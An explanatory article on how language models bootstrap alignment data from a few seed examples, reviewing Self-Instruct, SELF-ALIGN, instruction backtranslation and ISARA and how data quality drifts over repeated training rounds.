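# Bootstrapping alignment data from a few seed examples, and how quality changes over repeated rounds

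## How a language model can write its own alignment data

Bootstrapping alignment data means using a language model to expand a small set of examples into a large training set. People supply a few examples of how the model should answer. The model imitates them to produce hundreds or thousands more, and its developers then train it on the results. They can repeat the cycle, with each new model writing the training data for the next. This saves people time, because good examples are slow to write. *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2024) started with only 64 examples per task. The main risk is that most of the training data is never read by a person.

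### From predicting text to answering questions

For any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation, which may not be an answer. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a base model typically repeats the question, makes up further questions, adds background, or gives a rambling, unhelpful answer.

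Alignment data consists of prompts paired with answers that show the intended behaviour. In one invented pair, the prompt asks how to read a neighbour's email without her knowing, and the answer declines in a sentence and suggests speaking to her directly. In another, the prompt asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and the answer explains that cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch and recommends the freezer for bread that has to last. The data should include both kinds of pair, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse the bread question too. The seed examples are the small, trusted set of pairs from which the process starts.

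Supervised fine-tuning is further training that makes a model more likely to give particular answers to particular prompts. For a dataset $D$ of $N$ pairs, with prompt $x^i$ and answer $y^i$, it adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, D) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\left(y^i_t \mid x^i, y^i_{1:t-1}\right)$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of one example answer. At each token, the model is given the prompt and the example answer so far, and the loss grows as the probability it assigns to the answer's next token shrinks. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true or who wrote it. Li and Liu (2026) conclude from this, in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, that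 what fine-tuning can achieve depends on where its examples come from.

A model can also follow a pattern without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains several questions with good answers and then a new question, even a base model tends to answer it in the same way. This is called in-context learning, and the examples are called demonstrations. Lin and colleagues found that strong base models, given three fixed demonstrations and a short set of instructions, matched or beat some fine-tuned versions of the same models. The effect lasts only while the demonstrations are in the prompt.

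### The loop

Write $D_0$ for the seed examples and $M_0$ for the starting model, usually a base model. Round $k$ then has four steps.

1. The model $M_{k-1}$ sees some demonstrations and continues the pattern with a new prompt $x$. Some systems skip this step and take prompts from an existing collection.
2. The same model sees a set of demonstrations $S$, followed by $x$, and writes an answer $y$.
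3. A filter discards some of the pairs. The rest form the dataset $D_k$.
4. Fine-tuning on $D_k$, sometimes with older data added, produces $M_k$.

The model's prompt includes the demonstrations $S$ when it writes an answer, but its successor trains on that answer without them. The answer is sampled from $P_{M_{k-1}}(y \mid S, x)$, and training raises $P_{M_k}(y \mid x)$. For example, given the email pair and a few others, the model might write a question about secretly tracking a former partner's phone, along with a refusal. Its successor then learns to refuse that question with no examples in the prompt. Self-Instruct, an early system from 2022, goes through this process once.

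Systems that run the loop differ mainly in four choices.

A developer can show the model the same few demonstrations every time, draw them at random from a pool, or retrieve the ones whose questions most resemble the new one. Guo and colleagues retrieve them, using a separate model to turn each question into a list of numbers and putting the nearest matches in the prompt. A question about phone tracking would bring up the email pair before the bread pair. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) instead draws four at random from a pool of 48 that people wrote or revised. Guo and colleagues also allow demonstrations to include text from earlier rounds, so a bad answer from round one can become a demonstration in round two.

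Guo and colleagues then filter the generated pairs, removing questions too similar to those in the prompt, duplicates, answers that merely repeat the question, and anything under five words. A fluent but harmful answer to a new question would pass this filter. Other systems have a model grade each pair. This takes content into account but relies on the grader's judgement. The algorithm in *Step-On-Feet Tuning* tests the model after each round and stops if the model fails, instead of filtering individual answers.

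Developers must also decide which model each round of training starts from. If every round restarts from $M_0$, a fault in $M_{k-1}$ can reach $M_k$ only through the training data. If training continues from $M_{k-1}$, as in *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, $M_k$ also inherits the fault through the weights, along with any improvements from earlier rounds.

The last choice is whether to keep older data. Guo and colleagues minimise $\mathcal{L}(\theta, D_k) + \gamma\mathcal{L}(\theta, D_0)$ with $\gamma = 1$. Each loss is an average over its own set, so the 64 seeds in $D_0$ nominally carry as much weight as the several hundred generated pairs in $D_k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that many studies of repeated training delete all earlier data after every round, which they consider unrealistic for the initial training of large models. It is quite realistic in an alignment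 loop, where a developer can choose to train each model on the newest batch alone.

### Why a model can improve on its own text

A model can learn from its own writing because it writes with demonstrations in its prompt, and the same weights can behave much better with demonstrations than without. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on a task in which a 7-billion-parameter model had to choose the right software tool for a request. The model solved 42% of the cases without demonstrations and all of them with a suitable expert demonstration for each case. The researchers also read 50 of the outputs written with demonstrations and found the reasoning sound. This test was more favorable than the bootstrapping loop, because each demonstration was an expert response to the same request, while the loop's demonstrations answer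 other questions.

Fine-tuning makes the model behave by default as it does when prompted with demonstrations. Suppose a base model declines the email request in 5 of 100 attempts without demonstrations and in 90 of 100 with them. Training it on the answers it gave with demonstrations moves its refusal rate without them towards 90 in 100. Researchers call this context distillation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as compressing a context into the model's parameters, so that the model acts as if the context were still there.

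Li and Liu would class this as elicitation, which makes behaviour already within a model's practical reach more frequent. They contrast it with creating a capability, which lets a model produce something it practically could not before. They treat fine-tuning as a reweighting of the base model's answers, which multiplies each answer's probability by $p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)$, its probability in the training data divided by its probability under the base model. When the denominator is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large and the reweighting account no longer holds. This sets a rough limit on the loop, because a good answer that the model never produces, even with demonstrations, will not appear in $D_k$ for the next model to learn.

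According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its initial training, and later training mostly selects a style of response. If so, much good behaviour is already within a base model's reach. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing a base model with its aligned version token by token. At 77.7% of positions the aligned model's choice was also the base model's first choice, and at 92.2% it was among the base model's top three. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic. There are two reasons to read these figures cautiously. First, at each position the base model saw everything the aligned model had written so far, so it was continuing the aligned model's answer rather than writing its own. Second, the tokens that differed include "cannot" and "sorry", and a few such words near the start can determine whether the model helps with a request,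 however closely the two models agree afterwards.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest program that, given access to a model's weights, reaches a given score on a task. For one 32-billion-parameter base model, a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to reach 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without help, none of the base models they tested scored above 29.6%. At the shortest lengths, the best programs were prompts containing a few examples. This fits the idea that a small seed set can bring out much of a model's existing ability, although the program's length doesn't reflect the effort of finding it, and the tasks tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not values. *Represented but misread* (2026) found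 that in some models, including Gemma 3, fine-tuning reduced the information available at the point where the model answers.

A second round can extend the first round's gains only if $M_1$ still writes better answers with demonstrations than without them. Early evidence was encouraging. In *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, a fine-tuned model with demonstrations beat the base model with the same demonstrations in 55% of comparisons on one test, and by 42 wins to 30 on another. A later paper, *When Context Returns* (2026), gives reason for doubt. In most settings, models that had absorbed a context through training became less accurate when they were shown it again, and some answers that had been right became wrong.

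Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon took the trained side by default, and with further training they became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. The experiments steered the models with instructions rather than demonstrations, so the result applies to the loop only by analogy. If it does apply, a fault that becomes a default in round one will be harder to correct with better demonstrations in round two.

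### Kinds of drift

Drift is any systematic change in the data or the model's behaviour from one round to the next, including improvements such as a steady fall in harmful answers.

Error accumulation occurs when a model learns the mistakes in one round's data, then repeats and perhaps enlarges them. Suppose $M_0$ wrongly writes that the fridge makes bread stale by drying it out. $M_1$ learns this and recommends a damp cloth in answer to a different question, and $M_2$ then trains on both mistakes.

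In mode collapse, a model's outputs narrow to a few forms or phrases. In one run of *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, two of the five demonstrations were stock refusals. After three rounds, 60.4% of the model's answers took that form.

Model collapse is the degradation of successive models that train on text written by their predecessors. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of it, including rising error on real data, shrinking variety, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented ones, so the same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) traces collapse to three sources of error: a finite sample misses part of what a model can produce, the next model may be unable to represent the rest, and training fits it imperfectly. The sampling error is easy to calculate.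 If one answer in 200 mentions a crisis line, a batch of 500 answers has about an 8% chance of containing no mention of one ($0.995^{500} \approx 0.08$). If that happens, the next model trains without any example of it, and later rounds are less likely to bring it back.

### Measures of drift, and what they miss

The harmful-answer rate is the share of answers to a set of test prompts that a judge, usually another model, labels harmful. A model that refuses every prompt scores zero, the best possible rate, which is why Guo and colleagues scored helpfulness separately. The judge's labels can also be unreliable. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges recognise violent content better than dangerous financial advice, and that their verdicts can change when someone paraphrases the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a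 study of deliberate attacks on models, warns that real progress becomes hard to tell from measurement error once outputs stop resembling those on which the judge was validated. Repeated rounds may well cause the same kind of shift without any attack.

Judged win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. AlpacaEval, a common version, averages the judge's probability of preferring the tested model's answer across 805 instructions. It is biased towards longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that when one model was told to be concise and then to be detailed, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. The paper's corrected score, which estimates the result for answers of equal length, rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Newer judges still have this bias. *PRIMEAPE*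 (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than people did. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge also favoured its own family, which matters for any loop in which a model grades its own data.

Average answer length is worth recording because a win rate that rises along with length is ambiguous. Changes in length can also give early warning of trouble. In *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, answers grew longer at first and then shorter, and quality on writing tasks fell in the later rounds. Length doesn't measure content, though, so a correct two-line answer would look worse than a page of padding if judged by length alone.

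Lexical diversity measures variety of wording, for instance by counting distinct short runs of words. Semantic diversity measures variety of meaning, usually as the average distance between numerical representations of several answers to one prompt. The two can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of the Olmo 3 model. In one line of models, lexical diversity on story writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone measuring only wording would have seen an improvement. A fall in semantic diversity is not always bad, because it can result from fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83.4% of the fall remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming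 test.

ROUGE-L scores the overlap between two texts by the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Guo and colleagues use it to reject a new question that scores 0.7 or more against one in the prompt, and to test truthfulness by comparing an answer with true and false reference answers. The score doesn't measure meaning in either use. "Bread is better in the fridge" and "Bread is not better in the fridge" score 0.92. A question about getting into next door's inbox could share almost no words with the seed question about a neighbour's email, so the filter would accept it as new.

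## The first systems: one or two passes from seed examples to a dataset

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers worked out most of the procedure that later systems repeat. They made only one or two passes from seed examples to a trained model, so their results provide little evidence about long runs. But in their own checks they found several of the faults that matter more once a model trains on its predecessor's output.

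### Context distillation

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted base models to act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. They started with a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, in which the assistant is always polite and accurate. Two of these researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote the prompt without much planning. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, but models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour.

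A prompt of that length uses up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and the model has to process it every time it answers. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would remove the need for the prompt, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but it does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, where no list precedes it.

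Context distillation trains the model on its own prompted predictions instead. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $X$ a passage of text, the loss is:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Training teaches the new model to match, without seeing the conversations, the predictions that the original model makes with them. The passages come from a large body of ordinary text, so the model doesn't have to write any answers. At each token, the new model learns from all the probabilities the original model assigns. A loop that samples one answer per prompt loses some of that information, but produces text that people or programs can read and filter.

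Context distillation preserved most of the prompt's effect. Both the prompted and distilled models produced less toxic text than the original models, by similar amounts. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss. The prompt lowered the programming scores of small models but raised those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues suggested applying context distillation repeatedly, but left that for later work.

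Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, made this into a general training method. A "teacher" and a "student" start as the same model, but the teacher's prompt contains instructions or examples that the student's lacks. In one experiment, an 11-billion-parameter model scored 43.4 on ROUGE-L, averaged over ten tasks, when its prompt described the task and gave examples. Without that help, it scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after. The model wrote its own training inputs, as in a bootstrapping loop.

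Another of their experiments supports bootstrapping from seed examples over training on them directly. The task was to turn English questions into database queries, with four worked examples for each database. Fine-tuning on the four examples gave 13.4% accuracy. When the researchers instead put them in the teacher's prompt and trained the student on the teacher's answers to generated questions, accuracy reached 22.1%, compared with 27.7% for the teacher. With eight examples, the three figures were 18.9%, 27.9% and 28.2%. The student had an advantage over most later systems because Snell and colleagues trained it on approximate token probabilities rather than single sampled answers, which they warn give a noisier signal.

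In another experiment, the teacher was a small model that could add eight-digit numbers only by writing out its working. The researchers deleted the working from its output and trained the student on the rest. The student's accuracy at answering directly rose from 0 to 95%.

### Self-Instruct

The next step was to have the model invent the tasks as well. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues did this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and put them in a pool.

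1. GPT-3 receives eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that it generated earlier, and continues the list with new ones. The two generated instructions are there to increase variety.
2. It decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. Its prompt for this contains 31 labelled instructions.
3. It writes examples of the task. Usually it writes an input and then the answer, but for classification it writes the answer first and then an input to fit. In the usual order its inputs leaned towards one answer. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
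4. A filter accepts a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction in the pool is below 0.7. It also removes tasks that mention images, instructions of unsuitable length, answers that repeat the input, and identical inputs with conflicting answers.

In what Wang and colleagues call an iterative algorithm, only the task pool changes from one iteration to the next. The same GPT-3 model wrote everything, and they fine-tuned it once, at the end. A badly worded instruction could influence later instructions by serving as a demonstration, but a wrong answer could not affect later answers because the demonstrations for step 3 always came from the seed tasks.

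The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples for about $600. One of the researchers then checked 200 random examples, each from a different instruction. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the output was correct in only 58%. All three were right in 54%. If the sample is representative, roughly 35,000 of the answers in the training set were faulty. The filter could not catch GPT-3's answer to "What is your salary?", which was a few lines of program code. It also could not catch an explanation of how to buy a car anonymously with bitcoin by having the seller sign the buyer's payment, which would not work.

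GPT-3 still improved a great deal. Its ROUGE-L score on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language tasks, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written data, scored 40.8. On 252 new instructions written to resemble real requests, human raters judged GPT-3's answers acceptable only 5 percentage points less often than that model's.

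Wang and colleagues explain that most of the faulty examples were still partly correct or in the right format. GPT-3's low starting score supports this explanation. The original model tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should, while T5-LM, a base model with 11 billion parameters, scored 25.7 without instruction tuning. Much of GPT-3's gain therefore probably came from learning to give an answer and then stop, which it could learn as well from wrong answers as from right ones. A test of whether the answers were true might have shown a much smaller improvement.

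The faults in the data did make the trained model worse. Wang and colleagues had a stronger version of InstructGPT rewrite all the outputs, and GPT-3 trained on the rewritten set did 10% better in the human ratings than GPT-3 trained on the original. Adding more data of the original quality helped much less, with the gain almost levelling off by 16,000 instructions, less than a third of the set. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a reworded task can pass the overlap filter as new, but Wang and colleagues did not count how often this happened.

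They also expected the method to work best with large models, though they tested only GPT-3. This is plausible because Askell and colleagues' smaller models had trouble with a long prompt. A smaller model would probably write worse data and then learn from it.

### SELF-ALIGN and Dromedary

Self-Instruct gives the model no guidance on when to refuse a request or admit that it doesn't know. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) added written rules for this in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They applied their method, SELF-ALIGN, to LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, and named the resulting assistant Dromedary.

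The seed prompts were the 175 from Self-Instruct and 20 new ones. Each new seed represented a kind of question that a model cannot answer or is likely to get wrong, such as one about future events or legal matters. LLaMA-65B expanded the seeds into about 367,000 prompts.

The model received the same 16 principles and five demonstrations each time it wrote an answer. Under one principle, the assistant should discourage harmful activities; under another, it should admit when it lacks knowledge. Each demonstration includes a passage of "internal thoughts" between the question and the answer. In one, a user asks about the weather, and the assistant notes in its thoughts that the question needs up-to-date information and lists the principles that apply. It then answers that it has no weather data and suggests checking a forecast. The model wrote thoughts and an answer in the same way for each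 new prompt. It therefore had the principles in its context as it wrote, whereas in Constitutional AI a model answers first and then revises its answer using a principle.

After filtering, 258,878 pairs remained. Sun and colleagues removed the principles, the demonstrations and the thoughts, and fine-tuned LLaMA-65B to answer prompts directly. They report that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than the original model did with the full prompt.

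This model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited encyclopedia passages without addressing the question. The token limit may have contributed to the brevity. The principles and demonstrations took up about 1,800 tokens, so the researchers limited the thoughts and answer together to 256. To correct the problem, they made a second pass, called verbose cloning. They prompted the fine-tuned model to act as a specialist in long, detailed responses, collected 358,777 of its answers, and trained the original LLaMA-65B on them. In the notation of the loop, $M_1$ wrote the data for $M_2$, but $M_2$ started from the weights of $M_0$. A later version, Dromedary-2, used a base model with a longer context window and better demonstrations, and it improved on the first version without using verbose cloning.

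The table shows the share of answers or choices that met each standard. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs. In the HHH test, a model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers.

| Measure | LLaMA-65B | After the first pass | After verbose cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
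| HHH: harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| HHH: overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The gain in harmlessness is the clearest. Most of the gain in truthfulness came from answers that avoided saying anything false by saying little. After the first pass, 17% of the answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with 4% for the base model. Verbose cloning made more of the answers informative but slightly lowered some other scores, an effect Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". The fall in the overall HHH score from 0.85 to 0.83 is too small to establish this effect by itself, because it amounts to around four of the test's roughly 200 comparisons.

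Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare Dromedary's answers with those of other assistants. Dromedary beat Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and lost to ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated the answers partly on their detail, which would favour a model trained to be verbose. The researchers left human evaluation for future work.

They report using fewer than 300 lines of human-written text, compared with 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT. Their count excludes the prompt for verbose cloning and 910 training pairs about the assistant's identity, which they adapted from another project. Even with these included, the method takes far less human effort than InstructGPT.

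Two of Dromedary's failures were on questions that appear almost word for word in the five demonstrations. Asked about the weather in New York, it gave the city's population and area. Asked who Zhiqing Sun was, it invented a biography for the paper's first author, although in the demonstration for that question the assistant says it doesn't know and asks for more details. Both replies begin "Here is what I know about", a phrase from the demonstration about alpacas, which repeats text from Wikipedia. The model seems to have learned that demonstration's form and used it where a different demonstration applied. It still used the phrase after the demonstrations were removed and after a second round of training, and *Step-On-Feet Tuning* later treated overfitting to these five examples as a problem in its own right.

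### Instruction backtranslation

In Self-Instruct and SELF-ALIGN, the model wrote the answers that it then learned from. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used answers written by people and had the model write the instructions to match. They reasoned that the web must contain good answers to many possible instructions.

"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" began with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, many more than the other systems used, and fine-tuned LLaMA to predict the instruction from the answer. This backward model then generated an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from web pages. For a passage on jewellery, the instruction was to list the most popular diamond cuts of the Art Deco era.

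Many of the pairs were poor, because the passage was badly written or the instruction didn't match it. To filter them, a second model, $M_0$, scored every pair on a five-point scale. $M_0$ was LLaMA after ordinary fine-tuning on the seeds. The best pairs, together with the seeds, became the training data for $M_1$. In the second round, $M_1$ scored the same pairs again, and the pairs it selected went into the training data for $M_2$. The strictest selection in that round kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

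The rounds therefore changed only which pairs the model trained on. A model that chose pairs badly could make its successor worse, but it could not add errors to the text of the answers. Web pages also contain errors, and the grader had to judge the quality of each passage.

A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA improved steadily as the researchers added selected pairs, but adding unselected pairs brought no improvement, however many they used. The same approach worked at 65 billion parameters. The final model, Humpback, won 83.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while Guanaco, a LLaMA model trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source as the seeds, won 71.8%. Some of Humpback's lead may come from longer answers, since the selected answers were on average 55% longer than the seed answers and AlpacaEval favours length. Human raters also preferred Humpback to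 Guanaco, though they may share some of that bias. On six tests of common sense and general knowledge, the 33-billion-parameter version beat its base model on four and did worse on two. Its largest fall, from 58.6 to 46.4, was on a set of elementary science questions.

Li and colleagues also measured how well the graders chose, using 250 pairs, a fifth of which an expert had judged good. $M_0$ found only 9% of the good pairs, and 44% of its selections were good. $M_1$ found 44% of the good pairs, and 52% of its selections were good. To see whether better selection led to a better model, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 100 pairs chosen by each grader. The win rate was 35.7% with $M_0$'s choices and 37.7% with $M_1$'s, each with a margin of about 3 points. That difference is too small to show that $M_1$'s choices produced a better model. Even with pairs chosen by GPT-4, which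 had found 92% of the good pairs, the win rate was only 41.0%.

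## ISARA: retrieved demonstrations and repeated fine-tuning from 64 seeds

In each round of ISARA (Iterative Self-Alignment with Retrieval-Augmented in-context learning), the newest model generates the questions and answers used to train the next model. Guo and colleagues, who published it in January 2024, wanted a method that would work on small models. Self-Instruct and SELF-ALIGN had relied on much larger ones. ISARA guides the model only with examples, on the reasoning that a small model can copy the style of a good answer even if it can't apply an abstract rule about harm.

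### The algorithm

The process starts with a base model $M_0$ and a set $D_0$ of 64 question-and-answer pairs from one domain, such as hate speech. Round $k$ goes as follows.

1. The algorithm draws $C$ pairs from the existing datasets $D_0, \ldots, D_{k-1}$ and puts them in a prompt. The model $M_{k-1}$ continues the pattern with a new question. $C$ is 8 for safety and truthfulness and 6 for general instructions.
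2. The algorithm retrieves the $C$ existing pairs whose questions are nearest to the new one, comparing embeddings (numerical representations) from a model such as OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. $M_{k-1}$ sees those pairs, then the new question, and writes an answer.
3. After $N$ attempts, the filter's four rules remove repetitive or very short pairs. The rest form $D_k$.
4. Fine-tuning on $D_k$ and the seeds, with equal weight on each set's average loss, produces $M_k$.
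5. The process stops if fewer than $\alpha N$ pairs survived the filter, or after $\lceil C/2 \rceil$ rounds.

In the safety experiments, $C$ is 8, $N$ is 512 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. In round one, all the demonstrations come from the 64 seeds. Suppose the filter keeps 215 of the 512 attempts. In the loss, each generated pair has a weight of 1/215 and each seed a weight of 1/64, so a seed counts about 3.4 times as much. The stopping threshold is 153.6 pairs, so the run continues.

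From round two, each generated dataset supplies one demonstration and the seeds supply the rest. Round two uses seven seeds and one generated pair, round three uses six and two, and round four, the last that the algorithm allows, uses five and three. Guo and colleagues give the number of seeds as $C - k$, which is one fewer than these counts. That can't be right for round one, because no generated data exists yet to fill the remaining place. By either count, seeds make up at least half of the demonstrations in every prompt.

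This quota gives some protection against error accumulation, since a bad answer from round one can take only one of the eight places in a later prompt. The seeds' half of the loss adds some more protection. The stopping rule adds little, because it only counts the pairs that pass the filter, and the filter ignores answer quality. Training could continue while the model's answers got worse, as long as its questions were new. The algorithm also checks the rule after fine-tuning, so the model it returns may have trained on the smallest batch.

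Guo and colleagues don't state whether round two starts from the weights of $M_1$ or goes back to $M_0$. They halve the learning rate after each round, which would make sense if training continued from $M_1$ but doesn't prove that it did. They also don't explain how they chose the seed answers. Their safety dataset, BeaverTails, contains both harmful and harmless answers, and they describe sorting its questions by harm but not selecting safe answers. They presumably did select safe ones, since training on the seeds alone made the models safer.

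### Harmful answers

BeaverTails covers 14 kinds of harm. Guo and colleagues chose three that were difficult for their models, LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B, both base models from Meta. They ran ISARA separately on each kind of harm, with 64 seeds for training and 250 other prompts for testing. The judge was Beaver-Dam-7B, a classifier that other researchers had trained on BeaverTails.

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers. "Seeds only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the 64 pairs. The last two columns show the base model without fine-tuning, prompted with eight seed pairs that were either retrieved for each question or chosen at random.

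| Harm and model | Base model | Seeds only | ISARA | Retrieved prompt | Random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, LLaMA | 37.6 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Discrimination, OPT | 47.2 | 22.0 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 15.6 |
| Hate speech, LLaMA | 18.8 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Hate speech, OPT | 24.4 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Unethical behaviour, LLaMA | 24.8 | 12.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 12.0 |
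| Unethical behaviour, OPT | 24.0 | 21.6 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 |

ISARA beat ordinary fine-tuning on the seeds in all six tests, often by a wide margin. This is the best-supported result in the paper. The reported figure of 7.7% must be a misprint, because 7.7% of 250 prompts is not a whole number. The average that Guo and colleagues report elsewhere implies that the correct figure is 8.8%, which doesn't change the ranking.

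Two of their other claims are too strong. They write that ISARA does better than prompting with retrieved examples, the method that produces its own training data, but it did worse in two of the six tests, and for OPT on hate speech its harmful rate was almost double. They also write that retrieved examples consistently beat random ones, but random examples did better in two tests, by two prompts in one and one prompt in the other. With 250 prompts per test, two rates near 10% have to differ by about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and none of the six gaps between retrieved and random examples is that large. Averaged over all six tests, the harmful rate was 8.8% with retrieved examples and 10.5% with random ones, a small advantage for retrieval that could still be chance.

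### What the second round added

The next table shows the results for each round, averaged over the three kinds of harm. The last column is a control in which the model made 1,024 attempts in a single round, as many as in two normal rounds.

| Model | Base model | Seeds only | Retrieved prompt | ISARA, round 1 | ISARA, round 2 | Single large round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 29.5 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 22.1 | – |
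| OPT-1.3B | 34.8 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 21.9 | 18.5 | – |
| OPT-2.7B | 26.9 | 22.1 | 11.7 | 17.7 | 10.8 | – |
| OPT-6.7B | 31.9 | 22.2 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 27.1 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 12.8 |

Every model improved in the second round. LLaMA's harmful rate fell from 14.9% to 5.6%, while the single large round left it at 12.8%. For OPT-6.7B, two rounds and one large round differed by 2.8 points, which is close to the smallest difference that 750 prompts can detect. Guo and colleagues conclude that training in rounds works better because a fine-tuned model writes better data.

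The control doesn't quite show that, because it's unclear which weights round two started from. If round two restarted from $M_0$, the second model trained on only the newer half of the generated data, so its lower harmful rate would be good evidence that the newer data was better. If round two continued from $M_1$, the second model also had an extra round of training, including another pass through the seeds, and that alone might account for the improvement. Guo and colleagues don't report a run with two rounds of training in which $M_0$ generated all the data, which would separate the two explanations.

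The three larger OPT models behaved much as context distillation would predict. After one round, each was still more harmful than its base model prompted with retrieved examples. After two, OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B roughly matched their prompted base models, while OPT-1.3B was still more harmful than its own. For these models, the second round seems to have finished training in what prompting could already achieve. LLaMA-7B improved on its prompted base model, ending at 5.6% against 8.3%. The evidence that a second round can take a capable model beyond its own prompted behaviour comes mainly from that one result.

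LLaMA's first-round result is harder to explain. The model trained on the seeds plus several hundred generated pairs was more harmful (14.9%) than the model trained on the seeds alone (11.3%). The single large round was also no better than the seeds alone. The amount of training may have differed, since Guo and colleagues report two passes through the data for the seeds-only model but give no figure for ISARA.

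Retrieved demonstrations did not make OPT-350M's answers safer. Its harmful rate rose slightly, from 29.5% to 31.5%, so the model had no safer answers to train on. The rate was 34.9% after round one, then fell to 22.1% in round two, although the data had not obviously improved. The model may have become safer, or its answers may have become too empty or garbled to count as harmful. The harmful rate can't distinguish these cases, and Guo and colleagues give no sample answers from this model. They describe ISARA as suitable for models as small as 350 million parameters, but the evidence for this is weak because only one round showed an improvement.

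Their samples from the larger models show faults that the judge may have missed. One test prompt mocks poor people. OPT-6.7B, trained on the seeds only, repeated the mockery almost word for word. After ISARA, its reply condemned the mockery, then repeated one long sentence about respecting everyone's experiences until it reached the length limit. Guo and colleagues had seen such loops in early experiments and blocked them while generating data, but the trained model still produced them. LLaMA's reply to the same prompt was sensible but ended with the words "End of Conversation". A similar phrase opens each example in ISARA's prompts, so the model probably learned this from its own generated text. None of the four filter rules would remove the phrase.

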